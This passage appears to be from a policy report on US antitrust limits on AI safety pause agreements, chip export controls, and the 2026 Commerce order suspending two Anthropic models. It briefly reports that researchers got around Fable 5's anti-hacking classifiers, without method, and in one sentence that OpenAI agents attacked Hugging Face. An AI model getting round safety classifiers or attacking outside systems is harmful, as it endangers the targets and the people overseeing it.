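Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. If AI companies agreed not to train or release certain models, a court could well see that as a limit on output.

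The companies would prefer the rule of reason, but safety may not count as a defence even under that test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that courts could consider only how a restraint affected competition, not whether competition was good for the public, because Congress had already chosen competition.

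Lawyers for an AI company would therefore try to present a safety agreement as good for competition. Customers cannot see most of the dangers in a model, and a test that every developer used would help them compare models. That argument suits shared tests much better than a shared decision to stop development. The companies could also point to *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on output because college sport cannot exist unless the teams agree on some rules. But AI companies can build models without any agreement, and the NCAA lost anyway.

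### How a court might see a coordinated pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for a joint pause. Under this plan, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate the danger and resume work once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

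*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines the versions of this plan and finds that the more the labs commit to, the greater the legal risk.

| Version | What ties the companies together | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pauses | Only public pressure; each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each company has a contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but still resembles a joint restraint |
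| Binding agreement | The companies promise each other to stop | High, with a risk of per se illegality |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Largely disappears |

The shared auditor offers only limited protection, because courts can find one agreement behind a set of separate contracts. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, although Apple had signed a separate contract with each. A court could reason similarly about the pausing plan, because every company would sign up knowing that one company's failed test would stop its rivals' work too.

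Purely voluntary pauses are lawful but unlikely to last. Suppose two companies each value a joint pause at 8 and a joint race at 4. If one races while the other pauses, the one that races gets 10 and the one that pauses gets 2. Each company does better by racing, whether the other pauses (10 instead of 8) or races (4 instead of 2). So both race and get 4 each, when they could have had 8 each by pausing.

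A penalty of more than 2 for racing would make pausing the better choice. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the penalty would have to exceed 4, so a workable pause needs both inspection and punishment. Anthropic listed similar conditions in the essay that prompted Felstead's article. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that a credible pause needed a trigger, an end point and someone to settle disputes.

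Companies that agreed to pause AI development would each have a reason to cheat, just as each member of a price-fixing cartel gains by secretly undercutting the rest. Cartels try to prevent cheating with definite terms, messages between rivals, monitoring and punishment, and judges look for these as evidence of a conspiracy. A credible pause would have all of them in writing. The companies could make their agreement harder to prove by leaving the terms vague, but then none of them could tell whether the others were keeping to it.

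### Buist v. Anthropic

A lawsuit over an alleged pact of this kind was filed in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing down for safety. He wrote that the government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind each publicly agreed the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the day after Altman's reply, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

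On 18 September four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. The four are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country, and they ask for triple damages and an injunction. They say a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable than they would have been under competition. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

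The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. It also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the conduct was risky, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent.

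The case has several weak points. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required antitrust claimants to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just that rivals behaved alike. Executives who praise the idea of slowing down have not necessarily promised to do it, and Amodei may equally have requested a waiver because he thought no agreement could start without one. Lehane's confirmation is the claimants' best evidence, but it does not mention SpaceXAI, and the companies may have spent those weeks discussing tests.

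The claimants must also show that they lost something. They sued six days after the essay appeared, which left little time for any slowdown to make a chatbot worse. To calculate damages, they would need to estimate how much better the models would have been without a slowdown, and what the difference was worth to a subscriber. The injunction is a more realistic goal because it requires only a threatened loss.

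No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. If a judge lets the suit proceed, the claimants can demand the companies' messages to each other, so it could discourage safety talks long before anyone wins. The claimants' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, presents the suit as a safety measure. He told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements.

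### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits.

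For antitrust purposes, this agreement looks more like a safety standard than a flat ban does, because a developer with good safeguards could continue. Courts usually judge private safety standards under the rule of reason. But rivals would still be agreeing on how good their products may be, and a single number would make the terms easy for a court to identify.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. The *Buist* claimants might call this another public acceptance, although offering to work on a measure is not accepting a limit. Kaplan also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. That objection would matter to a court, because an agreement that restricts harmless models and allows dangerous ones is hard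 to defend as a safety measure.

### Guidance, section 708 and new legislation

The Justice Department and the FTC could explain which safety agreements they consider lawful. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into what should replace the guidelines, and several groups asked the agencies to cover AI safety. The Justice Department can also review a particular plan in advance and state whether it intends to sue. Singh points out in the University of Chicago's ProMarket that the department expedited such reviews for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

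Guidance from federal agencies would not have prevented *Buist*, because it does not bind private claimants or state attorneys general. Such guidance also depends on who is in office. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California on stricter emission limits than the federal government wanted. It dropped the inquiry a few months later. On AI, the acting head of the department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, has said he is open to "creative solutions" but must crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

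An existing statute on joint research gives somewhat firmer protection. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the statute guarantees courts will judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and that it can limit damages to the actual loss. It could cover joint work on safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect an agreement to pause AI development.

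Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could give AI companies a defence to antitrust suits when they cooperate to reduce risks. It lets the President or a delegated official approve "voluntary agreements" between companies to help provide for the national defence, after finding a threat to it. The Attorney General must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose. The defence covers companies that act within an approved agreement, including in private suits and suits under similar state laws. The government used the section in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

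The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a pause on models that excel at cyberattacks might qualify. But Congress wrote the section mainly to help companies supply more of what the country needs in an emergency, so using it to make them produce less would be a stretch. The safeguards are quite good, with official supervision, records of meetings and an expiry date. However, the section works only if the administration wants the agreement, and President Trump rejected calls to regulate AI in September 2026. Official encouragement without formal approval does not give companies immunity. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by saying that officials had known of it and approved, so promises like those in the White House accord of September 2026 are not enough by themselves.

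Two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 with two members of the House. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised the sponsors and support the bill, describes its terms. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that share information, help each other or jointly delay a model in order to address any of six risks:

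- misuse or theft of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- weak security that creates one of these dangers, or that one of the four countries exploits.

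A company that relied on the act would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing such a risk. It would need internal controls on how it used rivals' information, and would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risk worse.

The word "exclusive" could cause trouble because a joint delay also saves each company money and protects it from being overtaken, so claimants would say that safety was not its only purpose. A judge might answer that a side benefit is not a purpose, but a cautious company lawyer could not count on that. The bill follows a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks, which Congress passed 20 months after the agencies had issued guidance on this. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to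 defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

Congress could also order the pause itself. If a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a danger threshold, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. The statute would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary pact, though not developers in China. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon.

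### Would an exemption protect safety work or a cartel?

Opponents of an exemption reply that companies can already work together on safety. They can share test methods, warn each other about flaws and publish common standards without promising to withhold anything from customers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that passes safety information between its members, which also include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

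Supporters answer that fear of lawsuits stops even lawful cooperation. Just Security's example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale, and each company sees only part of the evidence. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter it. Yet Semafor cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against such copying. Lehane's statement in September also suggests that the fear does not prevent all cooperation. Most of the testimony about this fear comes from companies that would benefit from an exemption, though Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also thinks it may deter useful work.

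Zephyr Teachout, writing for The Capitol Forum, argues that if the big companies could collude, they could form a cartel that escapes the usual pressure from lawsuits. Collusion could weaken claims under the defect rules in the previous section, because a family suing over a chatbot can point to a competitor's safer design as proof that one was feasible. If every company had agreed on the same weak safeguard, the family would lose its best evidence.

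Limiting a model's release to selected companies can reduce risk, but it may also restrict competition. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from public release and gave more than 40 companies access so that they could fix security flaws, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Singh argues that this may breach section 1 of the Sherman Act, because members such as Google and the security company CrowdStrike could protect their products while smaller rivals waited. Releasing the model to everyone would have removed that advantage but also helped attackers. Singh proposes asking the Justice Department for a review, which would let officials limit how long the exclusivity lasted and what the members could share.

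Most of the antitrust experts on a November panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against competition after *Professional Engineers*. If that is right, guidance can reassure companies about sharing information, but not much about agreeing to a pause.

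Political opposition is a bigger obstacle for the companies than the law is. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and an antitrust exemption together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from the anti-monopoly side, called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law.

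## What can export controls on chips do about dangerous AI?

A pause among American developers would not bind developers in China. The US government's main way of slowing them is to control exports of the chips used to train and run AI models. Unlike product liability, an export licence requirement can take effect before anyone has trained a model.

### Controls on items, buyers and uses

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most controls depend on what the item is. Bullock and colleagues describe a Commerce Control List of more than 3,000 items that exporters need a licence to send abroad, or to send to certain countries. BIS also announces whether it will normally refuse licence applications (a "presumption of denial") or decide each one on its facts ("case-by-case review").

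Other controls depend on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and people that exporters cannot supply without a licence, and in December 2022 it added some Chinese AI chip companies with close ties to organisations that support the military. A third group depends on the use. An exporter who knows that an item will help someone build missiles or biological weapons needs a licence even if the item is not on the control list.

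The regulations also apply outside the United States, to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to many foreign-made chips whose design or manufacture relies on American technology. This matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, and many of them go to Asian data centres without entering the United States.

BIS can change these rules quickly because the 2018 Act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments first. Anyone who wilfully violates the rules can face up to 20 years in prison.

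### From the Nvidia letter to the AI Diffusion Rule

The letter BIS sent Nvidia in August 2022 covered the A100 chip and the forthcoming H100. On 7 October BIS turned the restriction into a general rule for chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. The rule also covered chipmaking equipment and items for Chinese supercomputers.

The measure of processing power, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

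The 2022 rule restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 on this scale and had links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing power but had slower links. They were legal to sell to China, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The rule dropped the test for link speed, so slowing a chip's links no longer helped it avoid the controls. It also considered processing power per unit of chip area, which made it harder to get round the limit by combining many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of only about 2,400 but had fast memory, making it good at running trained models.

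The most ambitious rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It extended chip licensing to the whole world and added a control on some model weights. Most exporters could still supply 18 allies and partners freely (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*), while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained largely shut out. The rule limited each remaining country to about 790 million TPP up to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, though approved data centre operators could get more. Small orders were exempt, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

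Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Chip companies and allied governments had objected to it, and two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The administration did not formally repeal it for another 18 months, and in the meantime exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

### Selling to China again

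The US government reversed its policy on direct chip sales to China more than once. In April 2025 it told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip there, then relented in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory speed from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule names Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20.

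An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to American customers. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, but only to check that the chips perform as described. None of the conditions concerns the safety of the models the buyer will train.

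By late November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of about 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, according to the Associated Press's *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The Pentagon had linked some of those buyers to the Chinese military.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one in Malaysia. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover the sale of computing capacity over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule BIS issued on 16 November 2026 greatly narrows this gap.

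Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A subsidiary elsewhere counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is based in China. Data centres networked to work as one unit count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a linked cluster between two buildings.

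The threshold is fairly low by the standards of frontier AI. These conversions use approximate figures for Nvidia's chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 |

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the threshold. About 760 similar chips would fit under it. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take 760 chips about five months. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power in one place, without a licence, to repeat that 2024 training run slowly, but not enough to come close to the largest training runs of 2026.

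The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

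The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Is the November rule a stretch?

The chip controls were meant to deny China military capability. Bullock and colleagues quote their stated aim of limiting China's ability to get advanced chips or develop AI for uses "contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The November rule goes at most slightly beyond that aim, since a rented chip in Malaysia can train a military model as well as one in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also presents the rule as a way to stop companies circumventing the existing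 controls.

The connection to military use has become looser, however. In May 2025 BIS warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese company would use chips abroad to train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The November rule depends mostly on where the customer is based and how much computing it gets, so it treats a Chinese car maker training a voice assistant the same as an army laboratory. BIS could reasonably answer that an exporter has no good way to tell what a rented chip is computing, and that the car maker might pass the model on.

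The rule's method stretches existing law more than its aim does. BIS made the licence requirement for shipping a chip depend on what the data centre will do with it, rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. That works well for new chips but less well for chips already installed, because a data centre can keep serving a Chinese customer without a new shipment. The regulations treat some changes of use abroad as a transfer that needs a licence, but these customers were using the chips before the rule existed. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about such earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

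The new rule is also hard to reconcile with the January one. If all 880,000 approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 14 billion, more than 1,100 times the November threshold. A government whose overriding aim was to hold back Chinese AI would be unlikely to approve so many, although a defender could argue that the licensed sales involve older chips and known buyers, while data centres abroad can rent out the newest chips.

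The press release says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. They may know more than BIS about China or finance, but the rule did not require them to know which models are dangerous.

### Smuggling and third countries

The controls have made advanced chips harder for Chinese companies to get, but smugglers have found ways to supply those companies. According to the Associated Press, investigators in Texas broke up a ring in 2025 that had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. In 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to a California company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars.

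The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer. US officials suspect it of passing large numbers of chips to Chinese companies. The Associated Press reports a criminal investigation by the Commerce and Justice Departments, but Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges as of 1 December and no confirmation from the Justice Department. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce American export controls and that Megaspeed's chips never entered it. Singapore is investigating whether the company made false declarations, an offence under Singaporean law.

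Prices give some indirect evidence that the controls work. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen sharply to $2.8 million. Buyers would not pay smugglers a premium if they could easily get the same chips legally, but we can't tell from the price how many chips get through.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls will backfire because Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips will build better ones of their own, and the United States will lose sales and influence. He has a commercial interest, but the argument is plausible in the long run. However, China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips before 2022, so the controls can at most have sped this up.

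### What the gap between American and Chinese models shows

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with published weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the gap in cybersecurity was about twice as long.

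The size of the gap does not show whether the controls worked, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. If Chinese developers would otherwise have been two months ahead, a three-month gap means that the controls set them back five months. If they would have been three months behind anyway, the controls achieved nothing.

Both estimates also compare models with published weights to closed ones, not Chinese models to American ones. Raschka put the best American model with published weights, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, although Amazon can buy all the American chips it can afford. Something other than export controls must explain that delay, and it may explain part of the Chinese one. Chinese developers can also catch up without more chips by reading published research or training on the answers of American models. If American companies keep their strongest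 models private, the gap between public models shrinks even if the gap between the two countries' best models grows.

A benchmark score also doesn't measure one of the most likely effects of a chip shortage. A company needs chips to serve its customers and run experiments as well as to train its best model. Chinese companies could build a model that matches an American model's score but run far fewer copies of their own, which would matter a good deal for an army or an economy.

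### Buying time for safety work

Some supporters of the controls value them for safety reasons that have little to do with the Chinese military. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable American lead would leave room to slow down and get safety right at a critical moment. Chip controls could help create such a lead without officials having to stretch the law, since a shortage of chips slows a rival whatever the reason for the controls.

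The lead improves safety only if American companies use it to make their systems safer, and the chip rules don't require them to. A company three months ahead of its Chinese rivals may be only a week ahead of another American company, and antitrust law makes it risky for the two to agree to slow down together. Even if they did, a three-month lead would allow only about three months of extra testing before the Chinese rivals caught up, unless they slowed down too.

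The chip controls do not directly address the safety of models made in the United States. An American developer can buy the newest chips for a data centre in Texas without an export licence, and BIS's chip rules do not require the developer to test the models it trains there. OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, is an American company that these rules were designed to keep ahead.

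## What happened when export law was used to withdraw an AI model?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law, which it had previously applied mainly to chips, against an American AI model. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the department sent a letter that led the company to switch off both models for all customers worldwide. The order lasted 18 days, and nobody has settled whether it was lawful.

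### From launch to withdrawal and back

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, they share one underlying model but have different restrictions. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so it gave the model only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

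Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NewsTimes reprinted its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to a "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States and among the company's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

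The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. According to Rozenshtein, former White House AI czar David Sacks gave the government's side, saying that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that officials imposed the controls only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

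If those tests are sound, they badly weaken the government's case, because a bypass that gives attackers nothing new is a poor reason to withdraw a model. But Anthropic was judging its own product. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the repair.

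The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials were worried about Mythos partners with close links to China. Tech Policy Press cautioned that reports of a China-linked group gaining access rested on a single source. It also reported that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

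On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed American institutions and their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The terms also let Lutnick reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,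 called the result a "fragile truce".

### The provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, or support their work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* names Russia, China and Venezuela among those countries. The section could support an order to keep Fable 5 away from a Chinese intelligence agency, but it offers much less support for an order that also covered civilians in countries such as Portugal.

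The government could answer that a Chinese agency might open an account through a Portuguese front company. That risk is real, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful software. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services, but the firm knows of no precedent for using this section against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

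Lutnick's other authority was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The section also sets out a process for agencies to consult each other and notify the public. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed that process. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

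Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered a similar question at a hearing in July. He said there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, because is-informed letters do not go through the process for licences (S&P Global, 2026). His answer is reasonable for section 744.22, which provides for such letters, but it does not explain how the department could rely on section 4817 without following the process in that section.

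The department also had to treat the models as "technology", which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a missile part or a machine tool. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any such item. The definition does include the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 at the latest, so it was not written with chatbots in mind.

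### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Even if Fable 5 was controlled technology, the department had to show that Anthropic was exporting it. For users abroad, that would normally mean sending the technology out of the country. For foreign nationals in the United States, it would mean a "release" of technology or source code to them, which the law treats as a deemed export to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

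A Fable 5 user receives only answers, not the model weights or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release.

BIS had taken a similar view in its advisory opinions on cloud services, which were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* summarises the position on software, under which a company could let foreigners use a program on an American server without exporting it, provided they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology.

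Here is how the earlier guidance and the June letter would apply to four people, assuming that the model was controlled technology:

| Person | An export under the earlier guidance? | Licence required under the June letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer on a work visa who handles the weights at Anthropic's office in California | Probably | Yes |
| French student in Boston who uses Fable 5 in a browser | No | Yes |
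| Canadian customer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 in a browser | No | Yes |
| Mexican citizen with permanent US residence who uses Fable 5 in Texas | No | No |

The best argument for treating access as a release is that a foreign developer can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers without seeing the weights, a process called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this, so it would have been awkward for Anthropic to argue in court that access releases nothing.

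Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If slow and imperfect reconstruction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make every chatbot conversation one. The comparison is good, although distillation may be much cheaper and more useful to a competitor than reverse engineering was when BIS drafted the exclusion.

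The regulations also exempt published software. According to the Harvard Law Review, this gave Anthropic a plausible way out, since Fable 5 was widely available. But this argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's better one, that users never received the software. If they didn't, it is difficult to say that Anthropic published it by letting them use it. The exemption suits a developer that puts its weights online for anyone to download.

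### Could the answers themselves be controlled technology?

Rozenshtein suggested that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the problem of release because Anthropic releases the model's answers to users, and an answer sent to Toronto leaves the country.

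This theory fits the actual danger better than the others do. Officials were worried about help with hacking, and the theory would let them control that help without restricting help with recipes or homework. It also treats a chatbot like a human consultant, who may need a licence to email controlled technical data to a foreign client.

But Lutnick restricted both models entirely. To justify that on Rozenshtein's theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point the two sides disputed. According to Harvard Law Review, answers nobody has yet requested also look like the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release.

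### The bill on remote access

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items covered by the export regulations. Supporters wanted Congress to give BIS this power explicitly, because the agency's own opinions had left remote access uncontrolled. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter.

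Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that the department lacked this power. This evidence gives Anthropic's side only limited support, because one chamber of Congress cannot change the meaning of a law passed in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power that officials already have.

The department's later conduct may be better evidence. Even when BIS restricted remote computing in November 2026, it did not adopt a general rule that giving someone remote access is an export, although Lutnick's letter had depended on that idea five months earlier.

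### The rule on model weights that BIS never enforced

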